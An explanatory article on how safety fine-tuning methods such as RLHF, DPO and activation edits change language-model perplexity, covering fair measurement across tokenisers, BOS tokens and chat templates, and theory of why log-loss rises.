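# Effects of safety fine-tuning on language-model perplexity across model families

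## What are perplexity and safety fine-tuning?

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. Lower perplexity means the model gave more probability to the words that came next. Safety fine-tuning is further training for a model that can already predict text, intended to reduce harmful outputs such as abuse, help with crimes or dangerous medical advice. This training changes the internal numbers the model uses to make predictions, so it can also change perplexity. Researchers who propose a new safety method therefore often report perplexity before and after applying it, to check that the model still handles ordinary language.

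### Tokens and next-token prediction

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, a program picks one of the candidates, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

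The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens before the model processes it. Most English tokens are close to whole words, but tokenisers cut other languages into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. Developers use different tokenisers, so raw perplexities are hard to compare between their models.

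Models learn to predict the next token during pre-training. The developer runs the model on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and at each position compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next. Gradient descent then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers in its network, to make that token slightly more probable. A model that has had only this training is called a base model.

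### Log-loss and perplexity

To score a model on a text, take the probability it gave to each actual token, take the natural logarithm, reverse the sign and average over the text:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $w_i$ is the token at position $i$. The average $L$ is the log-loss, and its unit is the nat. Perplexity is the exponential of the log-loss:

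$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L} = P(w_1,\dots,w_n)^{-1/n}$$

The right-hand form gives the same number by inverting the probability of the whole text and taking the $n$-th root. The root keeps long texts from scoring worse merely because they are long.

Suppose a model gives the four tokens in "Thanks for the help" probabilities of 0.1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25. The negative logarithms are 2.303, 0.223, 0.693 and 1.386, which add up to 4.605. The log-loss is their average, 1.151 nats, and the perplexity is e^1.151, or about 3.16. Equivalently, the four probabilities multiply to 0.01, and the fourth root of 1/0.01 is 3.16. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among 3.16 tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, and a model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 32,000.

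Because perplexity is the exponential of the log-loss, adding a fixed amount to the log-loss multiplies the perplexity by a fixed factor. A rise of 0.25 nats multiplies it by $e^{0.25}$, or about 1.28, which takes a perplexity of 3.16 to 4.06 and a perplexity of 20 to 25.7. The second increase is much larger in absolute terms, although the average loss per token rises by the same amount in both cases. The perplexity ratio, which is perplexity afterwards divided by perplexity before, is therefore usually a fairer summary of a change. The logarithm of this ratio is the rise in log-loss.

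Preference training, which comes next in a model's life, needs one more quantity. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The sum weights each outcome by its probability under $P$, so swapping the two distributions can change the result. Suppose a base model gives two possible next tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and a fine-tuned version gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The divergence is 0.64 nats when weighted by the fine-tuned model's probabilities. It is 1.61 nats when weighted by the base model's, because half the weight then falls on the token to which the fine-tuned model gives only 0.01. If real text followed the base model's even split, its log-loss would be 1.61 nats higher under the fine-tuned model than under the base model.

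### From base model to chat model

A base model continues a prompt but doesn't necessarily answer it. In an example that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, an early GPT model was given "Translate to French: The small dog" and continued with "The small dog crossed the road". Post-training is everything a developer does to turn a base model into a chat model, which holds a conversation and follows instructions.

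Safety fine-tuning usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. People, or other models, write example answers to many prompts, and the developer trains the model to predict those answers token by token. The loss is the same log-loss as in pre-training, but computed only on the answer's tokens. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI began this way when turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT, using about 13,000 prompts. Log-loss on held-back examples of the same kind stopped improving after one pass through the data, but human raters kept preferring models that had trained for longer, so the team made sixteen passes.

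Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers that people preferred. The language model then wrote answers of its own, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted it towards higher scores. Left alone, this process can find answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model that entered the stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual objective as

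$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \parallel \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $r$ the reward, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting model. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Besides holding the model to the kind of answer that the reward model can judge, the penalty preserves variety, since without it the model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. It takes its average over answers that the model in training writes. It does not directly measure how well that model still predicts a Wikipedia article.

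Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Their starting point is that the objective has an exact solution: the best model multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the total is 1. Turning this equation around expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities, plus a rescaling term that depends only on the prompt. A comparison between two answers to one prompt involves only the difference in their rewards, so the awkward term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute straight from pairs of answers:

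$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The preferred answer is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. $\Delta(y)$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of an answer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, the trained model and the reference model are identical, and the loss on every pair is $\ln 2$, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.405 when $\beta$ is 0.5, but only to 0.626 when $\beta$ is 0.1. With a smaller $\beta$, the model has to move further from its starting point for the same reduction in loss. The formula has no KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*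 (2025) describes the constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model.

Many current models go through a further stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. This stage rewards correctness rather than harmlessness.

### Where safety comes in

Whether these methods count as safety fine-tuning depends on the data and the reward. When training InstructGPT, for example, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness even when a user asked for something potentially harmful.

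*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes safety work at every stage of one model's production. Some developers filter toxic text out of the pre-training data, but Meta avoided aggressive filtering, partly to keep its base models useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech. For supervised fine-tuning, annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers and then wrote safe answers to them. For RLHF, they wrote more such prompts and picked the safest of several answers from the model, and Meta trained a separate safety reward model on their choices.

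In a last step, context distillation, Meta put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of risky prompts, collected the model's more careful answers, and trained the model to give those answers without the instruction. Meta used a new answer only where the safety reward model scored it above the original answer.

Touvron and colleagues trained six versions of the model, keeping about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and adding between none and all of about 100,000 safety examples. As the share of safety data rose, reward-model scores for safety rose and average scores for helpfulness stayed flat. These scores don't directly measure perplexity, but the experiment isolates the effect of safety data. Comparing Llama 2 with Llama 2-Chat would not, because the two models differ mostly in training for conversation and helpfulness.

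A safety edit directly changes a model's weights (the bulk of its parameters) or activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing text) to reduce harmful outputs, often with little or no gradient training. For example, in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier to find a direction in the activations associated with toxic language, then subtracted a multiple of that direction as the model ran.

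### The model families

A model family is a set of models from one developer and generation that share a tokeniser, an architecture and a training recipe. A few families recur in this research, mainly because their developers published the weights, so anyone can test them. Several family names cover more than one generation, but the table gives only one generation for each family except Llama. The figures for Llama 1 and Llama 2 come from Touvron and colleagues, and the token count for Llama 3.1 comes from Jurafsky and Martin. The remaining figures are rounded. M, B and T stand for million, billion and trillion.

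| Family | Developer | Year | Parameters | Pre-training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 2019 | 124M to 1.5B | not published |
| GPT-J | EleutherAI | 2021 | 6B | 400B |
| OPT | Meta | 2022 | 125M to 175B | 180B |
| Llama 1 | Meta | 2023 | 7B, 13B, 33B, 65B | 1T to 1.4T |
| Llama 2 | Meta | 2023 | 7B, 13B, 34B, 70B | 2T |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | 2024 | 8B, 70B, 405B | over 15T |
| Falcon | Technology Innovation Institute | 2023 | 7B, 40B, 180B | 1T to 3.5T |
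| Mistral 7B | Mistral AI | 2023 | 7B | not published |
| Gemma 2 | Google | 2024 | 2B, 9B, 27B | 2T to 13T |
| OLMo | Allen Institute for AI | 2024 | 1B, 7B | 2T to 3T |
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | 2024 | 0.5B to 72B | up to 18T |

The Llama 2 models differ in size but were all trained on the same 2 trillion tokens, which is about 286 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 29 for the largest. An apparent effect of size within this family could therefore be an effect of the number of training tokens per parameter.

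Making a language model safer may make it worse at predicting text, and the effect probably depends on the model. Yang and colleagues applied DPO to four base models, using the same 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic text, and measured log-loss on WikiText-2, a small public collection of Wikipedia articles. Log-loss rose by 0.07 nats in GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters), which multiplied perplexity by 1.07. It rose by 0.75 nats in Llama-3.1-8B, which more than doubled perplexity.

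An explanation of a rise in perplexity has to separate the effect of safety training from that of post-training as a whole, and both from artefacts of how researchers measure it. It also has to leave open what the rise means in practice. Predicting Wikipedia text less accurately is different from the alignment tax, a loss of general ability that *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured with tests of reading, reasoning and translation.

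## How can perplexity be compared fairly?

Perplexity depends on the model, the text, the tokeniser and the test settings. If any of the last three changes between the measurements before and after safety training, the result can look like an effect of the training or hide a real one.

### Existing text and generated text

Held-out perplexity is a model's perplexity on existing text from outside its training data, such as the test split of WikiText. Output perplexity is the perplexity of text that a model has written, scored by that model or another one. When researchers measure held-out perplexity before and after safety training, only the model changes, whereas the text also changes when they measure output perplexity.

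The two can move in opposite directions. In the earlier two-token example, fine-tuning moved the probabilities from 0.5 each to 0.99 and 0.01. On real text that follows the even split, held-out perplexity rises from 2 to about 10. When the fine-tuned model writes its own text, though, it picks the likelier token 99 times out of 100, and its perplexity on that text is only 1.06. In general,

$$L_{\text{held-out}} = H(P) + D_{KL}(P \parallel Q), \qquad L_{\text{output}} = H(Q)$$

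where $P$ is the distribution of real text, $Q$ is the model's distribution, and $H(Q) = -\sum_x Q(x)\ln Q(x)$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The second equation assumes that the model samples from its own probabilities and then scores the result. Training that narrows $Q$ lowers the output log-loss. If it also takes $Q$ further from $P$, it raises the held-out log-loss.

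Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, found such a fall in output perplexity. They fine-tuned Llama-7B and three sizes of Pythia, a family of research models, on about 100,000 examples from a public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They first used supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, then applied PPO and DPO separately to the resulting models. At every stage, they had the models complete sentence fragments that tend to draw toxic continuations, and computed the perplexity of the output.

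| Model | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Then PPO | Then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 7.10 | 6.32 | 6.25 | 6.15 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.78 | 6.64 | 6.43 | 6.40 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.55 | 6.08 | 5.92 | 6.02 |
| Llama-7B | 6.38 | 6.10 | 5.72 | 5.94 |

In Pythia-1.4B, perplexity fell from 7.10 to 6.32 after supervised fine-tuning and to 6.15 after DPO, a total drop of 13%. Li and colleagues took the drop as a sign that the outputs had become more predictable. It doesn't mean the models became better at predicting ordinary text, and it came with little gain in safety, since the net change in toxicity was negligible. The table also doesn't reliably show the effect of model size, because the learning rate for supervised fine-tuning was 50 times higher for the smallest Pythia model than for the largest.

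Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that DPO raised log-loss on WikiText-2 in GPT-2 Medium and Llama-3.1-8B. The two results come from different models and data, so they don't show perplexity both rising and falling in a single model. But they do show why a report of "lower perplexity after DPO" means little unless the reader knows whose text was scored.

Scoring text with a separate model solves part of the problem, because the scorer stays the same before and after training. The text still changes, however, and bad text can get a low perplexity. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested prompting, supervised fine-tuning and three ways of editing activations on Qwen3 and SmolLM3 models. The task was to make a model write about a given concept, such as carrots, or avoid toxic language. A separate model, OLMo2-13B,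 computed the perplexity of the outputs, and a larger model rated their fluency from 0 to 2. These ratings agreed substantially with human ratings.

Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and fluency was zero. A simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. Among five sample texts that Macocco and colleagues printed, the one with the lowest perplexity, 4.29, kept repeating that carrots are carrots. The one with the highest, 50.31, was a well-formed question, "What is the sound of the carrot?" After a few repetitions the next word is nearly certain, whereas the short question gives the scorer little context and contains an unexpected word.

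A safety edit that leaves a model repeating the same text could appear to improve its perplexity. The same problem could affect detoxification studies that use Llama 2 as the outside scorer.

### Different tokenisers

Held-out perplexity is hard to compare across model families because log-loss is usually averaged over tokens, and different tokenisers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. According to *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well language models fit text, models with larger vocabularies also tend to have higher perplexity per token because they spread probability over more options. Its preferred solution is to train all the models with one vocabulary, but nobody can do that for model families already released.

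The alternative is to keep the total log-loss and divide it by something that belongs to the text. *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) uses the number of words:

$$\text{per-word perplexity} = \exp\!\left(\frac{-\ln P(s)}{W}\right)$$

Here $P(s)$ is the total probability the model gives to the text $s$, and $W$ is the number of words in it. Bits per byte instead uses the number of bytes, the units in which computers store text. Most English characters take one byte each.

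$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\log_2 P(s)}{B} = \frac{N}{B}\cdot\frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

$B$ is the number of bytes, $N$ the number of tokens and $L$ the log-loss per token in nats. *Byte Language Models* (2026) applies this formula to 18,523 held-out documents, including web pages, books, code and Wikipedia articles. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) explains that the evaluation harness, a widely used testing program, reports per-word perplexity and bits per byte.

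Suppose two models each give the 5-word, 30-byte sentence "Safety training alters a model" a total probability of $2^{-30}$, or about one in a billion. Model A's tokeniser splits it into 6 tokens, so the loss is 5 bits per token and the perplexity is $2^5$, or 32. Model B's tokeniser splits it into 10 tokens, so the loss is 3 bits per token and the perplexity is $2^3$, or 8.

| | Tokens | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word | Bits per byte |
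|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 32 | 64 | 1 |
| Model B | 10 | 8 | 64 | 1 |

Model B seems four times better by per-token perplexity, the usual measure, although both models predicted the sentence equally well. The per-word figures are also much higher than the per-token ones, so the per-word results for Llama 2 and OLMo 2 can't be compared directly with per-token results.

Perplexity ratios don't entirely remove the problem. Suppose safety training makes the sentence eight times less probable under both models, which adds 3 bits to the total loss. For model A this is 0.5 bits per token, and perplexity rises by a factor of 1.41. For model B it is 0.3 bits per token, and the factor is only 1.23. Bits per byte rises by 0.1 in both. To convert a per-token perplexity ratio into a change in bits per byte, multiply its base-2 logarithm by the number of tokens per byte:

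$$\Delta\,\text{bits per byte} = \frac{N}{B}\,\log_2(\text{perplexity ratio})$$

This correction matters most when the tokenisers differ a lot, for example on languages other than English. The ratios alone are a reasonable guide when two families split English text into similar numbers of tokens.

Some researchers doubt that any such correction makes perplexities from different tokenisers fully comparable. One difficulty is that a model gives some probability to ways of splitting a sentence that its tokeniser never produces. The perplexity calculation omits that probability, and including it would mean summing over an impractical number of splits. *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) goes further by treating the tokeniser as part of the model, which makes per-word comparisons valid only between models with the same tokeniser.

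*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) makes a similar case against bits per byte, using untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. These models have learned nothing, so a neutral measure would score them equally. But bits per byte is tokens per byte multiplied by loss per token. As the vocabulary grows, tokens per byte falls and loss per token rises, and the two changes don't cancel out. On English web text, a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scored best. Two released tokenisers with vocabularies of 200,000 tokens differed by 0.88 bits per byte before training.

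Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no measure can have all three of these desirable properties: only the true distribution gets the best score, identical predictions get identical scores, and all untrained models get the same score. Bits per byte has the first two. It correctly measures how many bits a model and its tokeniser together need to encode a text, but it doesn't separate the model's contribution from the tokeniser's.

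This objection is serious for ranking model families by absolute score. It matters less for measuring the effect of safety training, because a model normally keeps the same tokeniser before and after. The change in bits per byte is then how many more bits per byte the trained model needs to encode the same text.

### The beginning-of-sequence token

Many tokenisers put a special marker, the beginning-of-sequence token, in front of a text. It carries no information about the content, but some models predict very badly without it.

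The reason lies in attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier tokens when processing the current one. A model has hundreds or thousands of attention heads, each of which must divide a fixed total of attention among the tokens so far, even when none of them is useful. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that heads avoid mixing in unwanted information by putting most of their attention on the first token, whose contribution to the result can be close to zero. In a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of attention goes to the beginning-of-sequence token. When the team removed this token from the input to Gemma 7B, attention spread more evenly over the other tokens, and changing a single word affected the model's internal representations much more.

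The token's effect depends on pre-training. Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters, some of them with the token always in first position. Leaving it out when testing one of these models raised log-loss from 2.69 to 7.56 nats, which multiplied perplexity by about 130. A similar model trained without a fixed first token had a log-loss of 2.69 nats with the token and 2.70 without it.

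Removing the beginning-of-sequence token also affects released models differently. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, tested several models on passages of educational web text of at most 64 tokens. Removing the token raised log-loss in Llama-3.1-8B from 2.66 to 2.79, a perplexity ratio of 1.14. In Mistral-7B-v0.3 it lowered log-loss from 2.44 to 2.39, a ratio of 0.95. Qwen and Pythia models don't use the token.

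Omitting the token raised Llama-3.1-8B's loss by almost twice as many nats as DPO added to GPT-2 Medium's in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. A researcher who included the token for a base Llama model but forgot it for the chat model could report a 14% rise in perplexity that training did not cause.

Gemma is the best-known model family that fails without the token. In *Bad test results using lm-evaluation-harness*, a post on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the user smart-liu described "terrible results" from Gemma-7B, although the same code worked well for other models. The cause was an old version of the evaluation harness that left out the token. After an update, the scores matched the published ones.

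Gemma 2 had the same problem on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. In *Gemma-2-9B-it scores*, another user, saishf, noticed that the chat model scored below a competitor it had beaten elsewhere on the same test. The maintainers found low scores for the base model as well. Their copy of the harness lacked a patch that adds the token for Gemma 2, and they reran the tests with it. Both cases involved test scores rather than perplexity, but the harness picks multiple-choice answers by log-probability, so the same error would affect perplexity too.

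The problem has also affected perplexity directly. *llama : require first token to be BOS* (ggerganov, 2023) changed llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models, so that its perplexity tool adds the BOS token to every chunk of text. The published perplexity values then had to change. As recently as April 2026, *convert : set "add bos" == True for Gemma 4* (ggerganov, 2026) switched the token on for the newest Gemma generation.

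The token also matters during fine-tuning. *Fixing All Gemma Bugs*, by the fine-tuning software company Unsloth, lists adding it as the most important caveat for anyone fine-tuning Gemma. If a safety team left it out, the training could go wrong, and anyone who then measured perplexity correctly would mistakenly attribute the damage to the safety data.

A program can also add the token twice, once through the tokeniser and once through the chat template. This seems to do little harm. In tests by Peng and colleagues, a second copy raised Llama-3.1-8B's log-loss from 2.66 to 2.68, although eight copies raised it to 2.93.

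### Chat templates and context

A chat template surrounds each message with markers that show who is speaking. Macocco and colleagues always used the template with instruction-tuned models. During fine-tuning, they presented each training sentence as the assistant's reply to "Tell me something." The log-loss then depends on how likely the sentence is as a reply, rather than as part of a document, as it would without a template.

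Perplexity can be worth measuring on either bare or templated text, but comparing a base model on a bare article with a chat model on the same article inside a template mixes the effect of training with the effect of the prompt. The template's markers can also distort the average if the program scores them along with the text. Suppose an article has 100 tokens with an average loss of 3 nats, and the template adds 20 tokens that the model predicts with near certainty. The average loss falls to 2.5 nats and perplexity falls from 20.1 to 12.2, even though the model predicts the article no better than before.

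Context length is the number of tokens a model processes at once, and longer documents have to be split into segments. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced a large public collection of text, used segments of up to 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 2,048 for GPT-3, and scored each token exactly once. The first few tokens of a segment are usually harder to predict because the model has little earlier text to use. Shorter segments contain a larger share of these tokens, so part of GPT-3's advantage in that comparison may have come from its longer context. For the same reason, results on 64-token passages, like those of Peng and colleagues, don't belong in the same table as results on 2,048-token segments.

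Overlapping segments reduce this penalty. The stride is the number of tokens the window moves forward at each step. With a window of 1,024 tokens and a stride of 512, the program scores only the last 512 tokens of each window after the first, so each scored token in those windows has at least 512 tokens of earlier text. This takes about twice as much computation as a stride of 1,024, which gives no overlap. Either stride is acceptable, but using different strides for the base model and the chat model would change the perplexity ratio.

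### A protocol for comparisons

1. Choose text that is unlikely to be in any of the models' training data, and use exactly the same text for every model.
2. Keep the context length and stride the same. Use the beginning-of-sequence token in the way that the family's pre-training did, and check that it appears once in each window. Run the main test without a chat template, and leave special tokens out of the average.
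3. Compare each model with the version that entered safety training, which isn't always the base model.
4. Within a family, report the log-loss before and after along with the perplexity ratio. Across families, compare these ratios if the tokenisers produce similar numbers of tokens, and otherwise compare the changes in bits per byte.
5. Report output perplexity separately, with the same outside scorer throughout and a measure of repetition beside it.

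## Why would safety training raise perplexity at all?

Pre-training fits a model's probabilities to real text, so almost any later change to them makes real text harder to predict. Lowering the probability of toxic documents, however, adds almost nothing to the loss per token, far less than the rises that Yang and colleagues measured, so most of a large rise must have another cause. One possible cause is a change of style that affects ordinary sentences. Another is interference, in which training on one kind of text disturbs predictions about another because both depend on the same weights.

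### The rise in log-loss

Let $p$ be the distribution of real documents, $q_0$ the model before safety training and $q$ the model after it. The average rise in log-loss for a whole document $x$ is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\ln q_0(x) - \ln q(x)\big] = D_{KL}(p \parallel q) - D_{KL}(p \parallel q_0)$$

Dividing $\Delta$ by the average number of tokens in a document gives the rise per token.

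If the starting model matched real text perfectly, the last term would be zero and the rise would equal $D_{KL}(q_0 \parallel q)$. A KL divergence cannot be negative, so no change to the model could lower log-loss. Real models are imperfect, and further training can improve them on a particular kind of text. For example, a model fine-tuned on encyclopaedic answers might predict Wikipedia slightly better. But pre-training has already used trillions of tokens to reduce log-loss on broad text, so further training can raise it much more than it can lower it.

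The ideal RLHF solution, which is also the starting point of DPO, makes the rise easier to analyse. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive it for whole texts, with a reward that is low for offensive ones:

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,q_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_x q_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

They interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. Taking logarithms gives $\ln q_0(x) - \ln q(x) = \ln Z - r(x)/\beta$, so the rise is

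$$\Delta = \ln Z - \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[r(x)]}{\beta}$$

Only differences in reward between documents affect $\Delta$, because adding a constant to every reward changes both terms equally. If $q_0$ matches $p$ and $r/\beta$ varies only a little, $\Delta$ is approximately the variance of the reward divided by $2\beta^2$, so halving $\beta$ quadruples it. Safety training therefore raises perplexity only slightly if the reward is the same for all ordinary text and lower for rare abuse, but much more if the reward varies with the tone, length and format of every document.

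### The cost of avoiding toxic text

Suppose 1% of documents are toxic, the starting model gives them the right total probability, and safety training cuts that probability to 0.1%. The other documents' share grows from 99% to 99.9%, and the rise in log-loss is

$$0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.001} + 0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.999} = 0.0230 - 0.0090 \approx 0.014 \text{ nats}$$

The reward formula gives the same answer. Toxic documents need a reward $2.31\beta$ lower than the others, so $\ln Z$ is −0.0090 and the average of $r/\beta$ is −0.0231.

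Spread over a whole document of 1,000 tokens, this increase in log-loss is 0.000014 nats per token, which would raise a perplexity of 20 to 20.0003. On a test set with no toxic documents, log-loss would fall slightly, because every non-toxic document would be a little more probable. WikiText contains little abuse, so a model that had learned only to avoid toxic documents should predict it about as well as before.

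Even cutting the toxic share to one in a million raises the log-loss by only 0.082 nats per document. The exception is a complete ban, as in Korbak and colleagues' example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Its ideal distribution gives every text with a curse a probability of zero, so a single curse in the test set would make the log-loss infinite. Ordinary language models never assign a probability of exactly zero, although they can come close.

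The measured rises are much larger than the one in the example. Yang and colleagues found a rise of 0.07 nats per token in GPT-2 Medium, which amounts to 70 nats over 1,000 tokens, about 5,000 times the increase in the example. A typical passage of that length became about $10^{30}$ times less probable.

Even a large change in the mix of documents a model expects raises perplexity only slightly if the model can identify the type of document early on. Suppose polite assistant replies made up 1% of documents and training raised the share the model expects to 99%. On the original mix, loss would rise by an average of 4.5 nats per document, or 0.0045 nats per token if each document had 1,000 tokens. After the first sentence of an encyclopaedia article, the model could distinguish it from a reply and predict the rest as before.

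A large rise in perplexity requires changes in the model's predictions throughout the text. If the trained model gave the actual next token a tenth of its former probability at 3% of positions and was unchanged elsewhere, average log-loss would rise by 0.069 nats, which is close to the rise for GPT-2 Medium. To produce the 0.75-nat rise in Llama-3.1-8B, the same tenfold drop would have to occur at about a third of all positions.

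### Which tokens change

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for such changes in chat models' answers. They had a chat model answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far. The two models had the same first choice at 77.7% of positions, and the chat model's choice was among the base model's top three at 92.2%.

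The remaining positions, 5% to 8% depending on the models, were mostly stylistic or cautionary words, such as "However", "Thank", "Here", "cannot" and "sorry". Words that stated the facts of an answer rarely changed. Lin and colleagues found similar patterns in Llama-2-Chat, Mistral-Instruct and Vicuna, a version of Llama 2 with supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF. The differences between base and chat models shrank as the answer went on.

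Safety-related changes are concentrated near the start of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and measured the KL divergence at each token between the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B and of Gemma-7B. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. A few tokens can also be enough to produce a refusal. When Qi and colleagues started the base Llama model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% without any further training.

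*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation based on gradients. Once the opening words of a refusal are in place, a base model already predicts the rest with confidence. Training changes confident predictions little, because the probability $p$ of a token changes with the model's raw score for it at a rate of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. The opening words, to which the base model gave low probability, therefore receive most of the update.

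Not all post-training follows this pattern. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety before they answer. Their divergence from the base model stays high throughout the answer on safety prompts but very low on general prompts. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) finds that reasoning models differ from other models largely in words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", which can appear anywhere in a chain of reasoning.

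If the changes were limited to the places where these studies found them, held-out perplexity would hardly change. A Wikipedia article contains few apologies and doesn't open with a reply to a request. Even if loss rose by 5 nats on each of five tokens in a 1,000-token article, the average loss would rise by only 0.025 nats.

But the studies scored answers rather than articles, and their methods can miss changes that matter for perplexity. Lin and colleagues looked only at tokens that the chat model chose, so they would miss a word it has learned to avoid, which could easily appear in a Wikipedia article. Comparing ranks can also miss changes in probability. A token can remain the first choice while its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.4, which adds 0.81 nats to the loss at that position.

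*Nudging* (2024) found that the base and chat models of Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OLMo disagreed more often where the base model was uncertain. Articles contain many such positions, for example at names, dates and the start of a new topic. If the pattern holds in articles, post-training alters predictions at the tokens that already contribute most to the log-loss.

### Interference through shared weights

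RLHF can change a model's predictions on ordinary documents because the model uses the same weights to answer prompts and to predict articles. An update that makes "sorry" more likely after a dangerous request can also shift predictions in text that has nothing to do with danger. The reward applies to answers to prompts, so a perfectly flexible model could change those answers and predict articles exactly as before. Real models are less flexible, and Korbak and colleagues point out that the ideal distribution may be one that no setting of the model's weights can produce.

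In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) showed this kind of interference in a small image-recognition network. They trained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell odd digits from even ones. The network got worse at recognising clothing, although the fine-tuning data contained no clothing and the training did not reward the decline.

Forgetting closely followed $D_{KL}(q_0 \parallel q)$ measured on the digits alone. A single curve fitted both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and accounted for 96% of the variation. To test whether divergence was the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting point. Training on those labels caused less forgetting than either ordinary supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

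The relation between divergence and forgetting is weaker in language models. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, divergence on the new task accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting on unrelated tests. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 across its models and tasks, or about 27% of the variation. Neither study trained models for safety or measured perplexity. They show that training can worsen performance on tasks outside the training data, but not how much of any rise in perplexity this effect explains.

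Interference from safety training may come largely from parts of an answer that have little to do with safety. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared a small Qwen3 model with a copy that had received a safety instruction. On 500 harmful requests, the difference between the two peaked within the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. It was especially large at openings such as "Sure" and "Certainly".

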